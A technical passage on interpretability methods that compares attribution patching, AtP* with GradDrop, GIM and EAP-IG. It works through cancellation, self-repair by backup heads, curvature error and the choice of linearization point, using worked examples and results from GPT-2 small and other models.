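Kramár and colleagues chose these three neurons, all on one prompt pair, because GradDrop had improved their estimates. The examples are evidence that the failure probably occurs in a real model, but not of how often.

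### The cost, and why averaging helps

GradDrop adds L backward passes. Dropping a layer leaves the gradients after it unchanged, so each pass can reuse them and start at the dropped layer, which reduces the total to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 full backward passes. For a model with 36 layers, that is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 37 forward passes, compared with four in total for ordinary attribution patching. This is far less than patching every neuron in Pythia-12B would take. But a researcher who wants only the ten most important components would use more compute on GradDrop than on verifying them.

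GradDrop's extra passes are easiest to justify for a single prompt pair. Suppose the true effects are the same across four pairs, but the gradient understates the indirect part by 5% on one and overstates it by 5%, 11% and 20% on the others. The estimates are 0.145, 0.055, 0.001 and −0.080. Their average absolute value is 0.070, so the component is no longer a false negative, even without GradDrop.

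Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, and that averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. They recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs, but plain attribution patching for neurons when a study covers many pairs.

Averaging can't remove an error that recurs. Zhang and colleagues found that an attention head's error is often similar from prompt to prompt, and that the errors left after averaging mostly share one sign. Their measurements include errors from all causes, so how often cancellation recurs is still unclear. But if the gradient overstated the indirect part by 11% on every pair, the average would be as wrong as the single estimate.

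GradDrop is also less useful for edge patching, and Kramár and colleagues leave it out of their recommended method for edges. Estimating each edge separately can already reveal opposing paths, and GradDrop's repeated backward passes would multiply the compute needed.

### Opposite signs across prompts

A component may raise the metric on some prompt pairs and lower it on others. Its average effect can then be close to zero even if only one path connects it to the output.

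For example, suppose a component's effect is +0.60 on half the pairs and −0.40 on the other half, which averages to 0.10. If the gradient gets the positive effects right but estimates the negative ones as −0.60, the estimates average to zero. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.60, so the component keeps a high rank. Taking them afterwards doesn't help, because the positive and negative estimates have already cancelled. Absolute values also can't help with cancelling paths, which cancel within each g. GradDrop can help with those, but it works within one prompt pair, so it can't stop estimates from different pairs cancelling.

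Kramár and colleagues measure this kind of cancellation as

1 − |ΣΔ| / Σ|Δ|

where both sums run over the prompt pairs. The result is 0 if all of a component's effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. It is 0.8 in the example. They report that such cancellation is frequent on IOI, but did not measure how many false negatives the early absolute value prevents.

Taking the absolute value early also changes what the method estimates. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, so they take the absolute value last. A component whose effects are half +0.50 and half −0.50 has zero importance by this definition, but an estimate of 0.50. Kramár and colleagues accept false positives of this kind because verification can filter them out. Someone who wants to know which components matter on individual prompts may not consider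 this component a false positive.

Other studies take the absolute value after averaging. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, averages each component's scores over 500 prompt pairs and then ranks the components by the absolute value of the average. This order matches the definition of an average effect, but the ranking can be wrong when estimates of opposite sign are inaccurate. The study uses integrated gradients with five steps, which probably reduces this risk.

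Scores can also cancel across token positions within one prompt when a researcher sums them into one score per edge. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once by summing signed scores over positions and once by summing absolute scores. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 7–13% of the total attribution cancelled across positions on prompts with a repeated prefix.

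Whether cancellation counts as an error depends on the intervention. If a researcher patches an edge at all positions together, opposing contributions offset each other, and the signed sum of the position scores is the right first-order estimate. If the aim is to find where in the prompt an edge matters, the scores should stay separate, because their sum can be small even when the edge has a large effect at one position.

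## Self-repair and redundant components

On IOI prompts, three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three together in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because other heads compensated for much of the loss. This is self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour in ways that offset the ablation of an earlier one.

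Self-repair can make the gradient misestimate the effect of ablating a head, because the repair counteracts the ablation's direct effect, as with any other cancelling paths.

The other problem is that Δ itself can understate a component's role. If ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 11%, even a perfect estimate of Δ will make them look unimportant. Checking the estimate with activation patching doesn't help, because patching measures the same small Δ.

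### When no single ablation has an effect

Let x and y be the outputs of two heads, each equal to 1 when the head works and 0 when it doesn't. In an OR circuit, the metric M is x + y − xy, which is 1 if at least one head works. In an AND circuit, M is xy, which is 1 only if both heads work.

| Circuit | Change to the heads | Effect of either alone | Effect of both | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
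| OR | From 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| OR | From 0 to 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| AND | From 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| AND | From 0 to 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Single ablations therefore miss the OR circuit and single restorations miss the AND circuit, although the gradient is exact in both cases. When both heads of the OR circuit are working, the slope in x is 1 − y = 0, so g = 0, which equals the true effect.

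Patching in both directions finds both circuits. A head's measured effect can depend heavily on the direction, as it does for head 9 in layer 9, the strongest name mover. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan et al.) used corrupted prompts with three different names, so that no name occurs twice. Restoring this head in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Ablating it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked 12th.

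### Why single scores don't add up

The last column of the table gives the part of the joint effect that neither single effect includes. For two components i and j in the same layer, with activation differences δᵢ and δⱼ, a Taylor expansion gives

Δᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + terms of third and higher order

where Δᵢⱼ is the effect of patching both and Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian that holds the mixed second derivatives. In the OR circuit, Hᵢⱼ is −1. Each single run changes only one of the two activations, so the joint term is zero there, and correcting each component's own curvature can't recover it.

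Adding up single scores therefore gives the wrong effect for a set even when every score is exact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads, the size of the published IOI circuit, has about 67 million such interactions, of which 325 are between pairs.

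*When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that measuring the pairwise terms for n components takes around n² Hessian-vector products. About n should be enough, because a single product along δᵢ gives the mixed derivatives of component i with every other component. For one particular set of components, it is simpler to patch them all together in a single forward pass, which includes every interaction exactly, but it is hard to know which sets to try.

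The effects of ablating components in different layers can fail to add up even if the model is linear. Suppose head B copies the output of head A, and M is B's output. Ablating either head lowers M by 1, and so does ablating both, because ablating B already cuts the path from A. GPT-2 small has a similar chain on IOI, from early heads that detect the repeated name to heads in layers 7 and 8. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of heads, with one head from each group, and in every pair each head had a smaller effect once the other was ablated.

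They also ablated much larger sets:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the heads in the circuit. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when it works, but push the model towards the wrong name when it doesn't. Knowing only that these heads help in the intact model would not be enough to predict this reversal.

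A fixed correction factor would not solve the problem. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais ablated one head and one MLP from an IOI circuit, separately and then together. For three pairs of names, the interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the sizes of the single effects. Khemais found no pattern in its sign, although three cases are too few to rule one out.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

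Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by ablating the name movers together and then looking for heads with a sizeable direct effect on the logit difference. They found eight, four of which behaved much like name movers.

Gong and colleagues measured how much these eight heads compensate. After they ablated the name movers, the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this response was repairing the damage, they repeated the ablation while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. This increased the loss in logit difference from 0.28 to about 0.85, so the backups' response had offset two-thirds of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

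But the eight heads don't all behave alike. In the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, three of the four backups that resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Other backups became more important when the name movers were absent. For example, ablating head 2 in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 without the name movers. Both studies can be right, since a few heads could produce most of the rise in the group's total. The studies also measured different things, and a head's direct contribution can grow without a matching change in its total effect.

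Some of the repair may come from a head that stops pushing the model towards the wrong name. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, normally pushes that way, so ablating it in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, ablating this head lowered the logit difference by 0.27. Nanda also found that a negative name mover and a backup head contribute more to the right answer after zero ablation of head 9 in layer 9.

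Layer normalization also contributes by rescaling the rest of the residual stream. Gong and colleagues credit *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) with identifying this mechanism. To measure its share, they repeated their ablations with every normalization divisor fixed at its value from the intact run. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so most of that growth came from changes in what the heads compute. This figure is for eight heads on one task, and other components may depend more on rescaling.

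### Self-repair in other models

GPT-2 may be unusually prone to self-repair. Nanda believes that OpenAI trained it with attention dropout, which sets each attention weight to zero with 10% probability during training. A model that relies on one head for a crucial connection will then often lose that connection, so training favors having a backup. Developers of newer models mostly don't use dropout. Nanda reports anecdotally that these models still have redundancy, but less of it.

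Self-repair also occurs between whole layers. Khemais cites *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that later layers compensate when an attention layer is ablated. An importance score from such an ablation therefore depends on both the layer's own role and this compensation.

Gong and colleagues looked for backups in eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In each model, they identified heads that became more important after the main ones were removed, then added these heads to an incomplete circuit. They completed the circuit better than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. Backups therefore seem to exist outside GPT-2, but a researcher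 could often find heads that work as well by taking the next-strongest induction heads. The comparison also measures only how well heads complete a circuit, not what fraction of an ablation's damage these models repair.

### Whether a gradient can flag a redundant head

Nanda suggests that the linear approximation may be "a feature not a bug" for redundant heads. When a name mover's output changes, the backups respond nonlinearly by adjusting their attention. Over the whole step from one prompt to the other, this response may cancel the name mover's effect, so that Δ = 0. But it may not cancel the effect at the start of the step, where attribution patching takes its gradient. The estimate may therefore be large and reveal a head that exact patching would miss.

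To see when this works, take a name mover that contributes 1 to the metric and a backup that fully replaces it. Let r be the rate at which the backup's contribution rises as the ablation begins, with the ablation running from t = 0 to t = 1. Then

Δ = −1 + 1 = 0, but g = −1 + r

If the backup's attention is saturated at first, r is close to zero and the estimate is −1, which is the name mover's direct effect. If the backup responds at a constant rate, r is 1 and the estimate is 0, so the gradient misses the head as well. If the backup responds quickly at first and then levels off, r might be 3 and the estimate +2, which wrongly suggests that the model would do better without the name mover.

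The size and sign of the estimate therefore depend on how the backup responds to a tiny change, and neither measures the head's importance. A large value may still be a reason to look more closely, but a small one doesn't rule out redundancy. Measuring the head's direct effect instead shows what it contributes before any repair.

Gong and colleagues provide a partial test. They scored methods by how highly each ranked the eight backups among 141 heads, a set that excludes the three name movers. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

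| Measure | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on edges | Intact | 0.581 |
| Exact single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Gradient estimate | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Change in the AtP\* estimate | Intact, then name movers removed | 0.938 |
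| Change in the size of the ablation effect | Intact, then name movers removed | 0.941 |

Attribution patching finds the backup heads slightly better than exact ablation, as expected from Nanda's argument. But the difference is small, and a researcher working down either list would test many irrelevant heads first. The argument also applies most directly to heads whose loss the model repairs, such as the name movers, whereas this test concerns the heads that do the repairing.

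The last row is the method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation. For each candidate u and a set S of primary components, here the name movers, the score is

(size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect in the intact model)

The size is the squared change in all the output logits, with more weight on tokens with higher probability under the intact model. A head that is equally important in both states scores zero, and a backup scores high. The method takes two forward passes per candidate, plus two that all candidates share.

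The gradient-based version in the row above does almost as well. The main problem for these heads is therefore measuring importance only in the intact model, rather than the linear approximation. A researcher can keep the speed of the gradient-based method by computing the estimates twice, once in each state.

The scores are high partly because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their effect after removing the name movers, which favors any method that measures effects in the same state. Still, the result depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average.

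Both versions require the researcher to know the primary components already. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always avoid this requirement. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same three values as an irrelevant component, so the two can't be told apart until the primary component fails.

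### Compensation inside one softmax

A single attention head can compensate for a change to one of its inputs, because its attention weights must add up to one. Lowering the score of one position moves weight to the others. If some of those positions carry the same information, the head's output hardly changes.

Suppose a name occurs twice in a prompt, and an attention head gives each mention a weight of 0.495 and all other positions together 0.01. Each unit of weight on the name adds 1 to the metric M and the other positions add nothing, so M = 0.99. Lowering the pre-softmax score of one mention by 10 moves almost all of its weight to the other mention.

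| Scores lowered by 10 | True change in M | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| One mention | −0.010 | −0.050 |
| Both mentions | −0.986 | −0.099 |

The joint effect is 50 times the sum of the single effects. The gradient is small for the same reason as the single effects. The slope from the query and key correction is αᵢ(γᵢ − b), where subtracting b accounts for the weight that moves to other positions. The gradient γᵢ on each mention's weight is 1 and the weighted average b is 0.99, so the slope is 0.005.

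GIM, which Edin and colleagues introduced in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), aims to correct for this redistribution. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Edin and colleagues found that redistribution systematically biases gradient-based methods. GIM therefore modifies the backward pass through the softmax to remove the part of the gradient that represents self-repair. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and takes about as much computation as attribution patching.

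The simplest way to remove redistribution is to drop b from the formula. The slope in the example then rises from 0.005 to 0.495, so both mentions stand out. But multiplying by the change in score gives −4.95 for each, which can't be a real effect because M can't fall by more than 0.99. Dropping b could also create false positives. If every position carried the same information, moving attention between them would change nothing, but the slopes would still be large. These numbers illustrate the idea behind GIM, but its actual rule for the softmax may behave better.

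Whether redistribution is a bias depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Changing one position's score moves weight to the others, so an accurate estimate has to include this shift. Leaving it out makes sense only when the goal is to find positions that matter together.

### Does GIM do worse than attribution patching?

Besides the top-5 error, which was larger for GIM in twelve of thirteen combinations of model and task, *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured what share of the true top five heads each method recovered. Here are some of the results, in per cent, with attribution patching shortened to AP:

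| Model and task | Top-5 error: AP | GIM | Top-5 heads recovered: AP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 54.71 | 87.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 25.65 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 30.56 | 77.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 71.35 | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 41.35 | 69.5 | 67.2 |

GPT-2 small on Greater-Than is the one combination where GIM had the smaller error, and even there it recovered fewer of the right heads.

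These tests compare estimates with the exact effect of patching one head while the rest of the model responds freely, which includes any repair by later heads. GIM is designed to leave out part of this response, so it should do badly wherever the response is large. The paper makes a similar point, describing GIM as aimed at the faithfulness of whole circuits, meaning how well a selected set of connections reproduces the model's behaviour. It leaves GIM out of its own tests of circuit faithfulness, so its results don't show whether GIM is useful for that purpose.

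The difference in targets does not explain everything, because GIM did reduce the error for the median head in Pythia-410M. A method could reduce the error for the typical head while increasing it for the important ones. The median-head comparison also used a separate set of 20 prompts.

The paper's results for factual completion in Gemma-2-2B are harder to reconcile. GIM recovered 29.1% of the top five heads, compared with 47.3% for attribution patching, yet the two methods have identical scores, to three decimal places, on all four measures of ranking quality. Averaging scores over prompts before ranking might hide some differences, but the methods are unlikely to match on all four measures if their top heads differ so much. At least one of these comparisons may contain a mistake, so the exact size of GIM's disadvantage is uncertain.

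The evidence favours attribution patching over GIM for predicting the effect of ablating a single head. A fair test of whether GIM achieves its own aim would compare its scores with the effects of ablating several components together, including backups that matter only once the main heads are ablated.

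## Large activation differences and the choice of linearization point

Attribution patching uses a single slope for the whole distance δ from the base activation to the source activation, but the actual slope can change more over a longer distance. When most of the error is second-order, doubling δ increases the error from, for example, 10% of the estimate to 20%. A researcher can choose an intervention with a smaller δ or take the gradient somewhere other than the base activation.

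### Size relative to the residual stream

The length of δ matters mainly relative to the length of the residual stream, because layer normalization discards the stream's overall length.

If a patch is perpendicular to the stream and r times as long, the linear estimate of the normalized vector is off by √(1 + r²) − 1. This error is 0.005 when r is 0.1 and 0.414 when r is 1, so making the patch ten times as long makes the error 83 times as large.

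The raw length of an activation difference is a poor guide to approximation error when comparing models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that the median change in a head's output was 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2 small. Yet the median errors of attribution patching on heads were fairly close, at 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 5.1% in GPT-2 small.

### Large and small patches in GPT-2 small

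Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. Attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs of individual heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of most whole layers. Its estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Even so, a plot of the residual stream estimates gave a rough idea of where the information moves.

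This pattern fits the argument about relative size. Patching the residual stream replaces all of it at one position, while one head's output is usually a small part of the stream. The first MLP adds its output when the stream contains little else, so that output makes up a large share of the stream.

The first MLP, which acts as an extension of the token embedding, may also be a special case. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, and Nanda thinks this layer helps the model treat the two operations differently. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and the model never has to process a point halfway between "John" and "Mary", so there is little reason to expect it to respond linearly between them.

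A large patch can also change several features that later components combine. If the metric is the product of two such features, as in the AND circuit, patching the whole stream can raise the metric from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate is still 0, because at the base the metric has zero slope with respect to each feature.

Nanda judged the estimates from scatter plots. *When Attribution Patching Lies* provides numbers for three models:

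| Model | Component | Median error | After one HVP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Pythia-410M | Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Pythia-410M | Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention heads | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MLP layer outputs | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The median error for the residual stream is eight to eleven times the error for heads. The approximation is as inaccurate for Qwen's MLP outputs as for a whole residual stream, so it is risky to rely on Nanda's finding that it works well for most MLP layers. The good results for queries and keys don't carry over to every model either, since the approximation produced false negatives in Pythia-12B.

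### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The kind of ablation also determines the length of δ. Let μ be the component's mean activation over a set of prompts, and σ² the average squared distance of its activations from that mean. For a matched pair of prompts, let ρ be the correlation between the two activations' deviations from the mean. These quantities determine the average squared length of δ, and the last column gives its square root for |μ| = 3, σ = 2 and ρ = 0.9.

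| Replacement | Average squared length of δ | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | \|μ\|² + σ² | 3.6 |
| Mean | σ² | 2.0 |
| Value on an unrelated prompt | 2σ² | 2.8 |
| Value on a matched prompt | 2σ²(1 − ρ) | 0.9 |

A value from an unrelated prompt is typically √2 times as far from the original activation as the mean is, because both activations deviate from the mean. A matched prompt gives a shorter δ than the mean does if ρ is above 0.5. Zero ablation is the worst of the four for a component with a large constant output, because it removes that constant along with everything that varies.

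*When Attribution Patching Lies* compared zero ablation with substituting values from other prompts in five settings, but did not test mean ablation. Zero ablation had the larger median error in four of them. The difference was usually small, as in Pythia-1B (13.8% against 12.8%), but on IOI in GPT-2 small, zero ablation's error was more than twice as large. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where the error was 9.4% for zero ablation and 13.3% for values from other prompts.

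Keeping the prompts similar helped more consistently in Gemma-2-2B. The median error was 7.4% when the source prompt differed from the base prompt by one random token, and 16.1% when the activations came from a different prompt. However, changing a single token doesn't guarantee a small patch. In one Pythia-1B run with a single changed token, the changes in activation were unusually large and the median error was 42.6%.

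Even in a well-matched pair, δ varies greatly with position. In Nanda's pair, the prompts are identical up to the second "John", so δ is zero at every earlier position. At the changed name, the residual stream in early layers mostly contains information about that name, so patching it replaces much of the vector.

An unrelated prompt also changes what the intervention measures. A name mover relies on information about which name occurs twice and where the names are. If a patch brings in the first piece of information from a prompt with different names, the two no longer match. Nanda points out that activation patching fails here too, so a more accurate estimate of its result would not help.

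### Four choices of gradient

If m(t) = M(a + tδ) is the metric along the path from base to source, the ordinary estimate is m′(0), the slope at the base. A researcher could instead use m′(1), the slope at the source; m′(½), the slope at the midpoint; or the average of m′(0) and m′(1).

To compare them, expand the slope around the midpoint. Let m′, m″ and m‴ without an argument stand for the derivatives there. At a distance s from the midpoint, the slope is

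m′ + m″s + ½m‴s² + …

The true effect is the integral of this slope from s = −½ to s = ½. The term in m″ cancels, because it is negative on one side and positive on the other, which leaves

Δ = m′ + m‴/24 + …

The slopes at the two ends are m′ ± ½m″ + m‴/8 + …, so their average is m′ + m‴/8 + …. Subtracting each estimate from Δ gives the leading errors:

| Gradient taken at | Leading terms of the error |
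|---|---|
| Base value | ½m″ − m‴/12 |
| Source value | −½m″ − m‴/12 |
| Average of both | −m‴/12 |
| Midpoint | m‴/24 |

Averaging the linear estimates taken at the two endpoints cancels their quadratic errors, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. The leading error of the average is −2 times that of the estimate taken at the midpoint.

The earlier cubic example, M(t) = t − 2t² + 1.5t³, has no terms above third order, so it follows this rule exactly. Its true effect is 0.5. The slopes at the ends are 1 and 1.5, and their average of 1.25 gives an error of −0.75. The slope at the midpoint is 0.125, which gives an error of 0.375.

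These are only the leading errors, and any of the four choices can fail when the function is saturated. The next table uses the sigmoid, as do the examples with attention weights.

| Move in x | True change | Base | Source | Average | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +2 | 0.878 | 0.020 | 0.840 | 0.430 | 0.840 |
| 0 to +8 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.003 | 1.001 | 0.141 |
| −8 to +8 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.000 |
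| 0 to +16 | 0.500 | 4.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.005 |

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints gives an estimate of about half the true effect for the move from −6 to +2, which would otherwise be a false negative. That estimate would probably rank high enough for verification. Averaging still misses the move from −8 to +8, because the function is flat at both ends. Using the midpoint gradient detects that effect, but the estimate is four times too large. It also misses the move from 0 to +16.

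### Reversed prompt pairs

The cancellation requires both slopes to come from the same function, with the rest of the model still in the base run. The slope at the source value must therefore be computed in the patched run, which already gives Δ exactly. The midpoint also needs its own forward and backward pass for each component, so neither method saves computation over activation patching.

The gradient in the unpatched source run is an affordable substitute, because one backward pass gives it for every component. It is also the gradient that attribution patching would use with the prompt pair reversed. The rest of the model differs between the two runs, however, so the metric is a different function of the activation. Call it M_s, and let Δ_s = M_s(a + δ) − M_s(a) be the effect of the same change there. With C and C_s for the curvature δᵀHδ in the base and source runs, the average of the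 two gradient estimates is, to second order,

½(Δ + Δ_s) + ¼(C_s − C)

If the curvatures are equal, the quadratic error cancels, but the result is still the average of two effects rather than the effect in the base run.

Take M = x + x² + 2xy, where x and y are both 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Patching x alone into the base run raises M by 2. The slope of M in x is 1 before the patch and 3 after it. Since x changes by 1, the average of these slopes, 2, equals the true effect. If the second slope is taken from the source run instead, where y is also 1, it is 5 and the average is 3. This is halfway between the effect of changing x from 0 to 1 when y is 0, which is 2, and the effect when y is 1, which is 4.

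This mixture can be useful. In the OR circuit with two redundant heads, ablating one head in the intact model has no effect, and the gradient there is zero. The gradient in the other run is nonzero, so the average estimates the head's effect as half the circuit's output. A researcher looking for redundant heads may prefer this estimate to the correct value of zero.

In their work on learned directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient at the midpoint between the base and source states, and their test sets include each pair and its reverse.

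### A metric with no slope at the base run

Researchers sometimes measure an ablation by how much it changes the whole output distribution, because this works for any task and doesn't require choosing two answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If pᵢ is the probability of token i in the base run and qᵢ its probability after the patch, the divergence is

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

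The KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the base run's output distribution and q is the patched run's, is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum before the patch, when q equals p. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token i is qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero at that point, so every first-order estimate taken there is zero, whatever the component does.

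The quadratic term is still there. Let rᵢ be the first-order change in the logit of token i when the activation moves by δ. Then

Δ ≈ ½[Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ)²]

This is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the base probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a patch raises the second token's logit by 1. The quadratic term is ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the true divergence is 0.095. This approximation is reasonably accurate, but one backward pass can't compute it for all components, because it requires the logit changes for each component separately.

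The problem arises only when the reference distribution comes from the base run. If the base run uses the corrupted prompt and the reference is the output on the clean prompt, the divergence generally has a nonzero slope at the base. A researcher can also avoid the problem by taking gradients at inputs between the two prompts.

### Integrated gradients for one component

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrated gradients on one component in an otherwise unchanged base run gives the true effect:

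Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt

The integral is exact for any smooth metric, however curved, but it can fail where the model's output jumps, as can happen with some sparse autoencoders. In practice, it is approximated by an average over S points, and their placement affects the accuracy. When a sigmoid's input moves from −6 to +2, its output changes by 0.878. With that range split into five equal intervals, using the gradient at the start of each gives an estimate of 0.779, while using the gradient at the midpoints gives 0.887.

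The method makes little sense as a replacement for patching if each component needs its own path, because ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. The same is true of a separate multi-step HVP for each component. The method saves computation only if many components share a path.

### EAP-IG

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a shared version for edges. An edge runs from a component u to a later component v that reads u's output, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the components are heads and MLPs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the metric at v's input, so it scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass.

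EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces that gradient with an average. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, runs the model on each blend and records the gradients at the inputs of all components. With δᵤ for the change in u's output between the two original prompts, the score is

δᵤ · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(blend k)

where ∇ᵥ is the gradient at v's input and K is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues use K = 5, with blends that are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. When K is 1, only the clean prompt is left and the method becomes ordinary EAP. The blends other than the clean prompt have a nonzero KL gradient, so EAP-IG works with that metric too.

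The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that EAP took 1.6 seconds and EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds on GPT-2 small with 100 examples.

Using more blends doesn't make the score converge to the effect of patching one edge, partly because all the components change together. In the earlier example with M = xy, EAP-IG gives each component 0.5, as a shared Hessian-vector product does, although patching either alone has no effect. The scores add up to 1, the effect of patching both, so they may be useful for finding components that matter together.

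The other reason is that a straight path between the embeddings is generally a curved path for the activations inside the model. Suppose a component's output is u = e², where e is an embedding value that moves from 0 to 1, and the metric is M = u². Patching u from 0 to 1 changes M by 1. At a point t along the path, u is t² and the slope of M with respect to u is 2t², which averages to 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the total change in u, so it gives 2/3 even with infinitely many blends and no other component involved. Integrated gradients on u alone would move u in equal steps and give 1.

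### What EAP-IG improves

Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG mainly by the circuits it finds. They selected edges with large absolute scores and gave all other edges their values from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives, where 1 means the performance of the full model and 0 the performance on the corrupted prompts. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small:

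| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6, and exact edge scores exceed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | EAP and EAP-IG do about equally well |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG is about 0.1 better in small circuits |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 better |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG's are much better |
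| Word to category | EAP-IG is much better |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, while EAP-IG gave it a high score. Nanda also found poor estimates for the first MLP. On GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again matched or beat EAP.

EAP-IG does not owe this success to more accurate estimates of each edge's effect, and the two examples suggest that a better circuit doesn't require them. Its average error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and the difference was small compared with the errors themselves. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the exact scores, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking overlapped more with the exact ranking only for about the top 50 edges.

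The appendix of Hanna and colleagues compares cheaper and more expensive versions:

- The average of the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG with five blends on every task except subject–verb agreement.
- EAP-IG with two blends did worse than this average. Its blends are the clean prompt and the halfway point, so for a metric that is quadratic along the path it removes only half of the error, while averaging both ends removes all of it.
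- A variant from Marks and colleagues, which interpolates the activations of one layer at a time, performed about as well as EAP-IG but takes longer, because each layer needs its own passes.

For someone who already runs EAP, adding a backward pass on the corrupted prompt is probably the best improvement for the computation it takes. But these comparisons measure circuits, so they only indirectly support the formulas above, which concern one component at a time.

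Later results also depend on how circuit quality is measured. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared EAP and EAP-IG on six model-task combinations, using two measures from a public benchmark, MIB. EAP-IG did better in all six on the first measure, which is how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers. On the second, which is how far the circuit's behaviour deviates from the model's, EAP-IG did better in the three combinations with GPT-2 and Qwen but worse in the three with Gemma-2-2B.

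### EAP-GP

Many points on a straight path can fall in flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed this in *EAP-GP* for an edge on IOI, where the first and last fifths of the path were flat. They argue that such regions distort the scores, and propose a curved path that avoids them.

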